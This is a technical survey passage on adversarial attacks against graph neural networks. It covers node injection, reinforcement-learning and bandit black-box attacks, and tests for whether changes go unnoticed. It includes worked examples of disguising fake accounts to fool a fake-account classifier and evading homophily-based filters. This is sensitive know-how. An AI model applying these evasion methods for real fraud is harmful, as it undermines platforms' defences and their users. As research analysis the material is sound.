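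Fixed limits also make injection attacks comparable. In their Graph Robustness Benchmark, Zheng and colleagues set precise constraints for attackers and defenders, provide datasets of several sizes, and keep a public leaderboard. Under limits like those in their example for Cora, an attack can't rank higher by using larger feature values than other attacks.

Those limits allow 20 edges per new node, but using all 20 involves a trade-off. Under the GCN's weights, a new node with 20 edges affects each neighbour, through one layer, about 31% as strongly as a new node with one edge would, but its total effect over all 20 neighbours is about six times as large. An attacker therefore does better with one-edge nodes when trying to flip a single well-defended target, and with many-edge nodes when there are many poorly defended targets.

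### AFGSM

In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) attack one target by injecting nodes before training. They try to lower the target's margin with their approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM), which uses Nettack's linear surrogate, Â²XW.

The surrogate lets the attacker choose a new node's words and edges largely separately. As with Nettack, the effect of adding a word to a node is the node's weight in Â² times a number that depends only on W. For a given new node, that weight is the same for every word, so the attacker can use W to find the most damaging words whatever edges the node has. The edges then determine how strongly those words affect the target.

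Wang and colleagues use the linear form to derive an approximate closed-form solution, which avoids most of the search. For comparison, they also adapt Nettack, Metattack and the fast gradient sign method to injection. The adapted Nettack must score every existing node as a possible neighbour of every new node in every round. In tests on five datasets, they report that their method, AFGSM, is much faster than these adapted methods and about as effective.

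They set three limits:

- The number of new edges may not exceed a budget. Edges between two new nodes count towards it.
- Each new node has as many active features as the average existing node.
- Two features may occur together on a new node only if they occur together on some existing node.

The second rule excludes the 110-word paper. In the invented example, a fake paper with the average of 19 words can reach −1.9, and it takes six such papers to flip the target that has 20 neighbours. The third rule checks only pairs of words, so it allows some larger combinations that no real paper contains. If "protein" and "neuron" share one paper, "neuron" and "lattice" another, and "protein" and "lattice" a third, a fake paper may contain all three words even though no real paper does.

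### TDGIA

*TDGIA* is an evasion attack that aims to reduce accuracy across a whole graph. It chooses the new nodes' edges before giving them features. The attack first scores every existing node for what the paper calls topological vulnerability, then attaches the new nodes, one after another, to those with the highest scores. Once the edges are in place, it optimises the new nodes' features using a smooth loss function.

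Choosing edges first makes sense because the attacker can tell from the graph's structure alone which nodes have few neighbours, and the predicted labels of those nodes are easier to flip. Ranking the nodes once also takes far less computation than testing edges and features together.

The order works less well when there are only two classes. If the vulnerable nodes around a new node include members of both, no single set of features can cause them all to be misclassified. This is less of a problem on Cora, which has seven classes, because features typical of one class could cause neighbours from the other six to be misclassified.

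To optimise the features, TDGIA needs gradients, which it takes from a surrogate, so its success depends on transfer to the victim.

### G-NIA

*TDGIA* and AFGSM can both use many new nodes. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that large numbers of new nodes might be noticeable, and limits the attacker to one, added after training. It first optimises that node separately for each target, which takes a lot of computation when there are many targets, because nothing learned from one carries over to the next.

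G-NIA, the faster version, trains a second model, called a generator, to produce the new node for any target it receives. The generator is trained once, and each later attack only requires running it. This helps a fraud ring that disguises accounts every day much more than an attacker with one target, for whom training a generator is likely to take more computation than optimising a single node. The generator also depends on the conditions it was trained under, so the attacker may have to retrain it if the platform changes its model. Other attacks learn an injection policy by trial and error, as in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), where one new node has to make the model assign a chosen label to the target.

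### PEANUT

In *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), the attacker queries the victim model once, reads its final outputs for every node, and computes the attack directly from them. This requires neither the surrogate model that AFGSM and TDGIA use to plan their attacks nor the generator that G-NIA has to train. By default, the new nodes' features are all zero, so the attack works only through edges.

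A node without features can still do harm by relaying the features of other nodes. In a two-layer model, it collects its neighbours' features in the first layer and passes the mixture back to all of them in the second. Nodes that were far apart in the original graph then affect one another.

For a linear GCN, the change in the existing nodes' outputs has a simple form. Let S_v hold the weights of the edges between existing and new nodes, after normalisation. Then:

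Z_new − Z = S_v · S_vᵀ · X · W

Kohli and Sikdar look for the S_v that makes this change as large as possible while the squared edge weights add up to no more than Δ². The answer is:

S_v = Δ · u · vᵀ

Here v is any unit vector with one entry per new node, and u is the dominant eigenvector of H·Hᵀ, where H = X·W. The vector u has one entry per existing node and captures the strongest common pattern in their scores. The attacker doesn't know W, so the black-box version uses the observed outputs Z in place of H. This no longer guarantees the largest change, but an inequality in the paper shows that a large value computed from Z implies a large effect on the model.

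Like SepAttack's formula, this one maximises how far the outputs move rather than how many labels flip. In the averaging example, each node has one score, positive for A and negative for B. In a linear model of that kind, the black-box attack adds the same multiple of Z to Z itself. If that multiple is positive, which is likely when neighbours resemble one another, every score moves further from zero and no label changes. With several classes, all nodes move in the same direction between the classes, but by different amounts, and those near a boundary can cross it. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that their method doesn't control where the change goes, but report that accuracy still falls in classification tasks.

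The edges are a larger obstacle in practice. Almost every entry of u is usually nonzero, so the formula links each new node to nearly the whole graph with edges of varying strength, some of them possibly negative. Δ limits the total squared weight, not the number of edges. On a social platform, a friendship either exists or doesn't, and no new account can befriend every user. The single query is also demanding because it must return scores for all nodes. Kohli and Sikdar note that filtering the model's input can prevent the worst of the damage, and their attack is better read as a warning to anyone whose model accepts arbitrary edge weights from outside.

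The table sets the four injection attacks side by side.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it sets edges and features | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFGSM | Data to train a linear surrogate | Approximate closed-form solution | Number of edges, with average feature counts |
| TDGIA | A surrogate with gradients | Edges to vulnerable nodes, then features | New nodes equal to 1% of targets |
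| G-NIA | A trained generator | The generator produces the new node | One new node |
| PEANUT | One query for all nodes' outputs | Edges from an eigenvector, zero features | Total squared edge weight |

### Whether injection is more realistic

Wang and colleagues make the usual argument for injection, that attackers can't normally alter existing users of a site such as Twitter or Weibo but can register accounts, follow people and comment on the same posts. Kohli and Sikdar also argue that attackers generally can't alter existing users, items and relationships.

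The argument is sound for the new node itself but weaker for its edges, because a useful new node has to connect to an existing one, and whether that takes consent depends on the system. A new paper can cite any older paper without asking. The standard version of Cora ignores the direction of citations, so the cited paper gains a neighbour that its authors never agreed to. Following an account or sending money to it often works the same way, while a friend request has to be accepted. The system's owner can reduce this exposure by passing messages only along edges that both sides have accepted, but this loses whatever information the other edges carry.

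The features have to be believable too. An attack algorithm outputs a row of numbers, and the attacker must create a profile, history or text that produces those numbers. The attacker cannot control some entries, such as the age of an account. A new node whose features differ greatly from its neighbours' also reduces the graph's homophily, which a defence can detect.

Other users' consent matters least when the attacker owns the target. In the earlier threat model for a fake-account classifier, a spammer wants their own account to pass as genuine and may create three new accounts that will accept its friend requests. Suppose class A means "fake" and the spammer's account is the averaging example's target with 20 neighbours. If the platform's checks keep new profiles from scoring below −1.6, the three accounts can lower the mean only to 0.23, and the spammer still has to persuade four existing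 users with scores of −1.6 to accept a request. If new profiles can reach −3.5, the three accounts flip the label without anyone else's cooperation.

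## Searching by reinforcement learning and other trial-and-error methods

Most of the attacks so far use a surrogate model or the victim's gradients. An attacker who has neither can still change the graph, see how the victim model responds and try again. But if the victim returns only labels, a useful change may have no visible effect until a later change flips the label.

Reinforcement learning is designed for delayed results of this kind. A program called an agent makes many practice attacks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. This produces a policy, a rule that takes a graph and a target and returns the next change. Like G-NIA's generator, a policy can be trained once and then used on many targets. Bandit and evolutionary searches also work by trial and error, but they start over with each attack.

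### RL-S2V

Dai and colleagues describe an attack on one node as a game with three parts:

- The state is the target node and the graph as it stands after the changes made so far.
- An action adds or deletes one edge.
- The reward is zero until the agent has made all m permitted changes. It is then +1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. If the victim returns confidence scores, the final loss can serve as the reward instead.

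Their attack, RL-S2V, uses Q-learning. The agent learns a function Q(s, a), the final reward it can expect if it makes change a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the state after the change. Training moves the agent's estimates towards the right-hand side, so the final reward gradually influences the estimates for earlier choices.

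The averaging example shows what the agent has to learn. The target scores 0.2 and its neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the attacker may make two changes, and the only nodes available as new neighbours score −0.7.

| First change | Mean after it | Best second change | Final mean | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a −0.7 node | 0.13 | Add another −0.7 node | −0.04 | +1 |
| Delete the 0.6 neighbour | 0.30 | Add a −0.7 node | −0.03 | +1 |
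| Delete the 0.4 neighbour | 0.40 | Add a −0.7 node | 0.03 | −1 |

None of the first changes flips the label, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell them apart. Their Q values show that the third one is wasted.

Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes are too many to score before every change. RL-S2V therefore chooses one end of the edge first and then the other, with a separate function for each choice:

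Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Q₁ gives each node the value of its best edge. The agent scores 2,708 nodes to choose the edge's first end and about as many to choose the second, roughly 5,400 in total. This would still find the best edge if both functions were exact. In practice, a graph neural network estimates them from each node's features and surroundings, so a trained agent can also attack new targets.

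The node-classification experiment tested only a small part of what the method allows. Dai and colleagues attacked a GCN and let the agent delete only a single edge within two steps of the target. The table gives the GCN's accuracy. The Finance dataset is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, built from one day of online transactions.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Finance |
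|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 71.6% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Largest gradient (white-box) | 71.3% | 63.0% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm (scores) | 71.2% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V (labels) | 71.2% | 62.7% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Best deletion, found by trying all | 70.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V came close to the best possible result with only labels, but this task hardly requires learning. If every paper had four neighbours, an attacker could try all of the about 16 possible edges with one query each. The agent also makes only one change, so its reward isn't delayed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the agent would add edges or plan several changes.

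In a second, more informative test, the agent learned from one set of targets and then attacked others without querying the victim about them. On Cora this lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletion and 70.8% for the best deletion. The policy thus achieved about 55% of the possible damage on Cora, and about two thirds on Citeseer and PubMed. Trying every deletion for the 500 new Cora targets would take about 8,000 queries. Dai and colleagues don't report how many queries the training used, so it is unclear whether the policy saved any queries.

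### ReWatt and strict rewiring

Rewiring, in the strict sense, replaces one of a node's edges with another, though researchers sometimes use the word for any change to edges. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, introduced ReWatt, an attack that uses this strict operation. Each rewiring deletes the edge between v₁ and v₂ and adds one between v₁ and v₃, where v₃ is exactly two steps from v₁. The graph keeps the same number of edges and v₁ keeps the same degree, while v₂ loses a neighbour and v₃ gains one.

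In the original averaging example, replacing the neighbour that scores 0.6 with a node that scores −1.6 lowers the mean from 0.40 to −0.33 and leaves the target with two neighbours. This swap takes two edge changes, one deletion and one addition. Using both changes to add neighbours that score −1.6 would lower the mean slightly further, to −0.40, but would give the target four neighbours. On a social platform, an attacker who owns v₁ can remove the old friend without anyone's consent and needs only v₃ to accept a request.

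ReWatt attacked only classifiers that assign one label to an entire graph, so its success rates don't apply to node classification. For each rewiring, its agent chooses an edge, then the end that will keep a connection, then that end's new neighbour. The victim model returns a label after each rewiring. The agent receives a reward of +1 when the label changes and a small penalty otherwise, which favours short attacks.

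On REDDIT-MULTI-12K, a collection of 11,929 social-network graphs, ReWatt changed the predicted labels of 38.7% of test graphs when it could rewire up to 3% of the edges, compared with 21.6% for random rewiring. Without the two-step rule, when v₃ could be any node, the rate rose to 42.8%. The rule could reduce the success rate more in node classification, because nodes two steps from the target in a homophilic graph often belong to the target's class.

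The case for rewiring as a subtle change rests on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix. The second-smallest eigenvalue measures how hard it is to split a connected graph into pieces. To a first approximation, one rewiring changes an eigenvalue λ by:

Δλ ≈ (x₁ − x₃)² − (x₁ − x₂)²

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the values of λ's unit-length eigenvector at the three nodes. The first term comes from the added edge and the second from the deleted one. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, so their values at nearby nodes are similar and both terms are small. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13, the eigenvalue changes by about 0.0005. Adding an edge from v₁ to a distant node with a value of −0.20 would change it by about 0.09.

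The argument is limited because it doesn't cover large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors can differ sharply between neighbours, and because much of the benefit comes from choosing a nearby v₃ rather than from deleting an edge in exchange. In the example, adding the edge to v₃ without deleting anything would change the eigenvalue by only 0.0009.

Rewiring can also break a graph apart if the deleted edge is the only link between two regions. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 20% of the successfully attacked graphs had more separate components afterwards. An equal number of ordinary additions and deletions left 87% of those graphs with more components. The theory assumes that the graph starts out connected, but these graphs averaged 2.6 components before the attack, and the second-smallest eigenvalue of a disconnected graph is already zero.

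### NIPA

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Q-learning to poison a graph with new nodes. The attack, NIPA, also chooses labels for these nodes, which join the training set. NIPA therefore requires a system that trains on labels supplied by outsiders, such as a marketplace where sellers categorise their own products. It wouldn't work on a platform whose staff label the accounts.

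For each new edge, the attack uses three linked Q-functions to choose a fake node, a node to connect it to, and a class for the fake node. With 28 fake nodes in Cora-ML, or 1% of the graph, these choices have about 556,000 possible combinations. Making the choices one at a time requires scoring about 2,900 options.

At this size NIPA adds about 160 edges, and it rewards the agent after each one because a single reward at the end would give little guidance. Each time, the attacker trains their own GCN on the altered graph, and the agent receives +1 if this GCN's error rate on a validation set has risen and −1 if it hasn't.

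The table gives the victim GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after it trained on the altered graph. Its accuracy without an attack was 85.4%.

| Attack | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges and labels | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| FGA, adapted to injection | 82.1% | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| NIPA with random labels | 80.4% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| NIPA | 79.0% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

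Choosing the labels lowered accuracy by only about two points more than assigning them at random. The results at 10% also assume that the attacker has a lot of access. The attacker adds 281 labelled nodes to a training set of about 281 genuine ones, so about half of the labels the victim learns from are fake.

The fake nodes would also be easy to recognise. Sun and colleagues give each one the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and describe the result as similar to real features. But most words occur in few papers, so their averages are close to zero and the noise is much larger. If the real features are zeros and ones, a fake paper would have a negative or fractional value for nearly every word.

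### G2A2C and the target-aware attack

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor selects changes to the graph, and the critic estimates the expected reward from the current state. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat changes that led to a higher reward than the critic's estimate.

Lan and Yuan describe G2A2C, from 2023, as an actor-critic attack that treats node injection as a series of decisions. They argue that methods of this type often generate a new node's features before its edges, which weakens the coordination between them. Their own attack, TIRBA, published in July 2026, shares information between the choice of features and the choice of edges. It also finds the class that the victim model ranks second for the target node, and moves the new node's features towards the average features of the accessible nodes in that class. The reward is the increase in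 the victim model's loss after each action, so the attacker needs the model's confidence scores.

The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate when each attack injected one node with one edge. The rates include nodes that the model misclassified before the attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Random new node | 23.7% | 37.0% | 62.8% |
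| G2A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 81.2% |
| PGD, adapted to injection | 48.0% | 58.6% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% |

TIRBA leads G2A2C by 31 points on Cora but by less than eight on PubMed, where even a random node raised the error rate by 39 points. Such a large effect without any learning suggests that the features allowed on PubMed were already powerful.

These results don't test the joint choice of features and edges that motivated the method, because TIRBA always connects a new node to the target first, and a budget of one edge then leaves no other edges to choose. The limit on features is also looser than it appears, because the attack produces values between 0 and 1 rather than whole words, and training only penalises nodes that exceed the limit.

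### Bandit search

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of many slot-machine levers and sees only the payout from that lever. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) treats each set of edge changes around the target as a lever. The attacker must know the target's neighbours and see the model's confidence scores for it, but doesn't train an agent.

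The attack keeps a list v with one number between 0 and 1 for each possible edge of the target. It repeats these steps, by default 50 times:

1. Choose a random direction u and move v a tiny distance δ along it.
2. Flip the edges with the highest values, five by default, and query the victim.
3. Compute the loss L, which is the target's classification margin, with a floor that limits how far below zero it can go.
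4. Estimate the gradient as (N / δ) · L · u, where N is the number of nodes.
5. Move v against this estimate by a step size η and project it back onto the budget.

Each gradient estimate is very noisy but takes only one query. A more conventional method, which tests each possible edge separately, takes 2N queries per estimate, or 5,416 on Cora.

The bandit attack succeeded on more than 80% of targets in three citation networks, and sometimes on more than 90%, while RL-S2V reached at most 80%. Wang and colleagues report that RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the bandit attack to reach a similar success rate.

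It is less clear that the gradient estimates are responsible. The paper sets η to 10⁻⁴ and δ to 10⁻⁶ for node classification. On Cora, with a margin of 0.5, step 5 moves a typical entry of v by about 2,600 before the projection, though the entries must lie between 0 and 1. If the code uses the same formula and settings, each update erases almost everything learned from earlier queries. The attack would then amount to guessing sets of edges at random until one works. A fair baseline would be the best guess from a random search with the same 50 queries.

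The theoretical guarantees mentioned in the paper's title concern regret, the total loss over all queries minus the total from the best fixed choice. Wang and colleagues prove that, on a graph with N nodes, regret grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4) over T queries. The proof assumes a convex loss, which they acknowledge often doesn't hold. Ignoring the constant, the bound is about 980 for 50 queries on Cora, but regret over 50 queries can't exceed 100 anyway, because the margin lies between −1 and 1. The bound on average regret per query falls below 1 only after N² queries, or about 7.3 million, so the guarantee is irrelevant to an attack that makes 50.

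### EvA

An evolutionary search keeps many candidate attacks and improves them over generations. The genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues worked this way, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues found it far weaker than gradient attacks on larger budgets. Their version, EvA, attacks many nodes at once and leaves the model's weights fixed:

1. Create a population of candidates, each a random list of edges to flip.
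2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the victim's accuracy on the attacked nodes.
3. Compare small random groups of candidates and select the most damaging from each as parents.
4. Create new candidates by joining parts of two parents' lists.
5. Replace some flips with random ones, each of which must touch an attacked node that the victim still classifies correctly.
6. Return to step 2 with the new population.

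EvA tests whole lists of flips, whereas a gradient describes each flip separately, so EvA can find edges that do harm only in combination. In the averaging example, deleting the 0.4 neighbour leaves the mean unchanged at first, but lowers it once the attacker has added a −1.6 node.

Most of EvA's improvement over a basic genetic algorithm comes from using accuracy as the measure of success (step 2). With 5% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, a basic version using a conventional loss left the GCN's accuracy at 78.9%. Restricting the random flips lowered this to 72.5%, using accuracy as the measure of success lowered it to 54.0%, and doing both lowered it to 53.0%. This fits the earlier finding that some losses waste the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. EvA can use accuracy directly because it searches without gradients, whereas PR-BCD needs a smooth substitute.

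Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. The advantage was smaller on a network of computer products sold by Amazon, where EvA beat PR-BCD by 4.3 points with a 1% budget and by 1.9 points with a 10% budget.

On large graphs, EvA divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks the groups one after another. With a 10% budget on OGB-arXiv, this lowered accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 63.5% without the division. Dividing the nodes also improved PR-BCD, so a fair comparison should use it in both attacks.

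Accuracy can't guide the search when there is only one target, because it is always 0% or 100%. In that case EvA uses the tanh margin, which requires the model's scores. PR-BCD did better with one edge change per target and EvA with two or more. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

### Which attacks are black-box in practice

None of these attacks needs the victim's gradients, but the access they do need varies widely.

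| Attack | Feedback from the victim | Queries | Training and other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | Labels, or scores if available | Training total not reported; none for new targets | An agent trained on practice targets |
| ReWatt | A label after each rewiring | Training total not reported | An agent trained on practice graphs |
| NIPA | None | None | The full data, and a new GCN for each added edge |
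| TIRBA | Scores after each action | Not reported | An actor and a critic, plus features of accessible nodes |
| Bandit search | The target's scores | 50 per target by default | No training, but the target's neighbour list |
| EvA | Predictions for all attacked nodes | One per candidate in each generation | No training, but the nodes' true labels |

Lan and Yuan don't report how many queries or how much training G2A2C used, so their comparison doesn't show whether TIRBA needs more of either to reach its higher success rate.

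NIPA is a grey-box attack that makes no queries to the victim model, because the attacker uses their own GCN in its place. It mainly requires computation, with about 160 training runs for each practice attack on Cora-ML at the smallest budget.

EvA can treat the model as a black box, but an outsider may still be unable to use it because it needs so many predictions. A hypothetical run with 500 candidates and 200 generations would need predictions for 100,000 altered graphs. EvA can combine many of these graphs into one large input, which saves time for someone running the model on their own computer, but an outsider would still need the service to accept all those graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations may be unrealistic. EvA is more useful to an owner testing their own model for weaknesses.

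The bandit attack is the closest to practical if the service returns scores for graphs that users submit. On a live platform, the attacker would have to make the changes and wait for a response for each query. The budget of five edges applies only to the final attack, but 50 trials with different sets of five could involve up to 250 edges, most of which the attacker would have to undo.

The earlier threat model for a fake-account classifier allowed only ten observations, all of labels, which rules out the default bandit attack. Once trained, a policy like RL-S2V's could still act without new queries, but training it on the platform would use up the ten observations almost at once. The attacker would need to train it on a similar system elsewhere, and Dai and colleagues tested their policy only on new targets for the same model.

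## Checking whether the changes would be noticed or would alter the right answer

A small budget doesn't guarantee that an attack would go unnoticed or that the target's old label is still correct, though papers often treat it as evidence of both. Five new friendships look ordinary on an account with 300 friends but strange on an account with two. They could also mean that the account has a new owner, in which case a new label might be right.

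### Nettack's degree test

In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. Zügner and colleagues let Nettack change an edge only if the degrees in the altered graph still fit almost the same power law:

1. List the degrees of all nodes with at least d_min neighbours, and estimate α from the n nodes on the list: α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ).
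2. Do the same for the altered graph, and for the two lists combined.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of each list under its own power law (l₁ and l₂) and of the combined list under a shared one (l₁₂).
4. Accept the change only if Λ = 2(l₁ + l₂ − l₁₂) is below about 0.004.

Λ is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as their exponents move apart. Two lists drawn independently from the same power law would exceed the threshold 95% of the time, but that figure isn't the chance of catching an attack, because the altered graph isn't an independent draw. It shares nearly all its degrees with the original, so Λ starts at zero. Anyone who rebuilds the test should also check the likelihood formula, since the paper adds a sum of log-degrees that should be subtracted for a power law.

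If 2,000 nodes are on the list and α is 2.5, Λ reaches the threshold of 0.004 when the sum of the log-degrees has changed by roughly 2.7. A target with four neighbours could therefore gain seven more, each of which already had four neighbours, and stay just inside the limit. This would hardly change the graph as a whole, but it would almost triple the target's degree, and an owner who tracked each account's friend count would probably notice.

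An attacker can also leave the statistic unchanged. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) describes a swap that replaces the edges i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j. All four nodes keep their degrees, so Λ doesn't change. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, each swap turns two same-class edges into two mixed ones. Enough of these swaps make a homophilic graph heterophilic.

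Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, has the same weakness. Li and colleagues, who developed SGA, proposed measuring how much an attack changes it. An attacker who swaps only edges whose ends have matching degrees doesn't change it at all. The attacks that Li's group examined didn't take this precaution, yet they changed it by less than 1% on Cora and PubMed. ReWatt's eigenvalue argument also concerns the whole graph, so it is little use for judging what happens at one node.

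When Zügner and colleagues switched off Nettack's test, the degree distribution drifted steadily away from the original as the attack made more changes. The attack still succeeded with the test on, so the test rules out some edges but does not protect the target.

### Nettack's word test

A second test covers feature changes. Deleting a word from a paper is always allowed, but an added word has to fit the words already there. Zügner and colleagues link two words if they occur together in at least one paper. They then imagine a walker who starts at a random word of the target paper and moves to a random linked word. For a paper with the set of words S, the chance of arriving at a new word i is:

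p(i | S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ / dⱼ, summed over the words j in S

Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of words linked to j. The attacker may add word i if this chance is more than half of its highest possible value, which it would reach if i were linked to every word in the paper.

Suppose a paper contains three words that are linked to 10, 20 and 100 other words. They contribute 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and a new word's total must exceed half their sum, or 0.08 (the factor 1/|S| cancels). A new word linked only to the first scores 0.10 and passes. A new word linked to the other two scores 0.06 and fails, even though it is linked to more of the paper's words. Links to specialised words count for more than links to common ones.

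The test made the changes look much more natural. With the test, the words Nettack chose most often for papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already occurred in at least 25 papers of that class. Without it, Nettack often chose words such as "david", which occurred in none of them, and "efforts", which occurred in two.

The test can still miss several kinds of odd change. It links two words if they appear together in just one paper. It compares each added word with the paper's original words but not with the other added words, so it can accept two additions that have never appeared together. It also ignores edges, so a paper on learning theory could pass with a plausible vocabulary even if all its citations were to biology papers.

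### Homophily as a warning sign

Comparing a node with its neighbours would catch that last case. Chen and colleagues, whose 2022 study of injection supplied the node budgets quoted earlier, use a measure called node-centric homophily:

h_u = cos( r_u , X_u ), where r_u = Σ Xⱼ / √(dⱼ d_u), summed over the neighbours j of u

It is the cosine similarity between a node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. It needs no labels, so both the attacker and the owner can compute it.

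Suppose a target has features (1, 0) and two neighbours, each with features (0.8, 0.6) and four edges. Its homophily is 0.80. If an attacker links the target to an existing node with features (−0.6, 0.8) and four edges, counting the new link, its homophily falls to 0.45. If the attacker instead injects a node with features (−1, 0) and connects it only to the target, homophily falls to −0.32. The injected node lowers homophily more for the same reasons that it does more damage to the prediction.

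Chen and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of injection. For every edge u–v that an ordinary attack adds, they inject a node w linked to both u and v, with features chosen so that w changes u's scores exactly as the edge would. The attacker can then improve w's features further, so injection does at least as much harm as adding edges when the model is linear and has no defence. The proof counts one new node as equivalent to one new edge, although w has two edges. But they also prove that each improvement step either makes w less similar to the target or leaves the similarity unchanged. In their plots, injection produced a cluster of nodes with homophily values far outside the original range, while edge edits barely changed the distribution.

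This suggests a simple defence. Before passing messages, the model removes every edge between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold makes their injection attack less harmful than the edge attack it came from. The proof assumes that a node's features reveal its class perfectly, in which case the model could classify nodes without the edges. With zero-one word features, two papers have a similarity of zero only if they share no words, so a fake paper can get past a threshold of zero by sharing one word with the paper it links to. A higher threshold stops more fakes but also removes genuine citations between papers with different vocabularies.

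### HAO

An attacker who expects this defence can plan for it. Chen and colleagues add a term to the attacker's loss and call the result the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO):

minimise L_atk − λ · (average h_u over the injected nodes)

The weight λ sets how much damage the attacker gives up for a more natural appearance. Suppose one fake profile has an attack loss of −0.6 and a homophily of −0.3, while another has an attack loss of −0.4 and a homophily of 0.5. With λ = 0, the attacker prefers the first. With λ = 0.5, the totals are −0.45 and −0.65, so the attacker prefers the second.

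The table gives the accuracy of the best-performing model that prunes or down-weights dissimilar neighbours, first under the plain attack and then with HAO added. PGD adds edges at random and optimises only the features. AGIA, from the same paper, also uses gradients to choose the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
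| PGD, plain → HAO | 83.1% → 52.6% | 74.7% → 69.1% | 84.9% → 79.3% | 68.2% → 55.4% |
| TDGIA, plain → HAO | 83.4% → 57.0% | 74.8% → 60.9% | 88.3% → 74.8% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| AGIA, plain → HAO | 83.4% → 47.2% | 74.7% → 70.2% | 85.2% → 75.1% | 68.1% → 59.3% |
| Features only, no edges | 61.8% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

Pruning almost neutralised the plain attacks on Cora and Citeseer. With HAO, all three attacks made the best of these defences on Cora less accurate than a network that ignores edges. The most heavily defended models, which Chen and colleagues strengthened with normalisation and adversarial training, stayed more accurate. Their best accuracy on Cora fell from 87.3% to 75.3% under AGIA with HAO.

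HAO discourages low homophily but does not forbid it, so a node can still have low homophily if it does enough damage. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because strict clipping would have removed all the injected edges. They count an attack as unnoticed if the pruning models still make errors. This measures whether the attack gets past a particular filter, but a human moderator or a filter that looks at account age might still catch it.

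### Copying the target's profile

HAO has a cost when the victim has no defence, because the attacker gives up damage for nothing. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, try to avoid this cost with an attack called QUGIA, which queries the victim instead of training a surrogate. For each new node, it works as follows:

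1. Choose a target that has many neighbours among the nodes under attack. Link the new node to the target and to some of those neighbours, picked at random.
2. Copy the target's features to the new node.
3. Pick K features and move each to the far end of the range found in the graph. For a word feature, this means adding or deleting the word.
4. Query the victim. Keep the new set of changes if it lowers the attack's loss, and otherwise return to the previous set.
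5. Update the probability of picking each feature, using the results so far, and repeat from step 3 until the attacked nodes are all misclassified or the queries run out.

The attack needs no homophily term because the new node starts as a copy of the target. It therefore resembles the target and, if the graph is homophilic, probably the target's neighbours too.

The table shows results with new nodes equal to 5% of the graph. The undefended figures are averages over three ordinary models, and the defended figures are averages over three models that filter out dissimilar neighbours. Liu and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but some exceed 0.98 on Citeseer, where unattacked models reached only about 75% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The figures are therefore probably relative to each model's accuracy before the attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

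| Dataset and models | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | AGIA with HAO | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, undefended | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.815 |
| Cora, defended | 0.984 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| Citeseer, undefended | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Citeseer, defended | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.942 | 0.839 |
| OGB-arXiv, undefended | 0.900 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.778 |
| OGB-arXiv, defended | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.765 |

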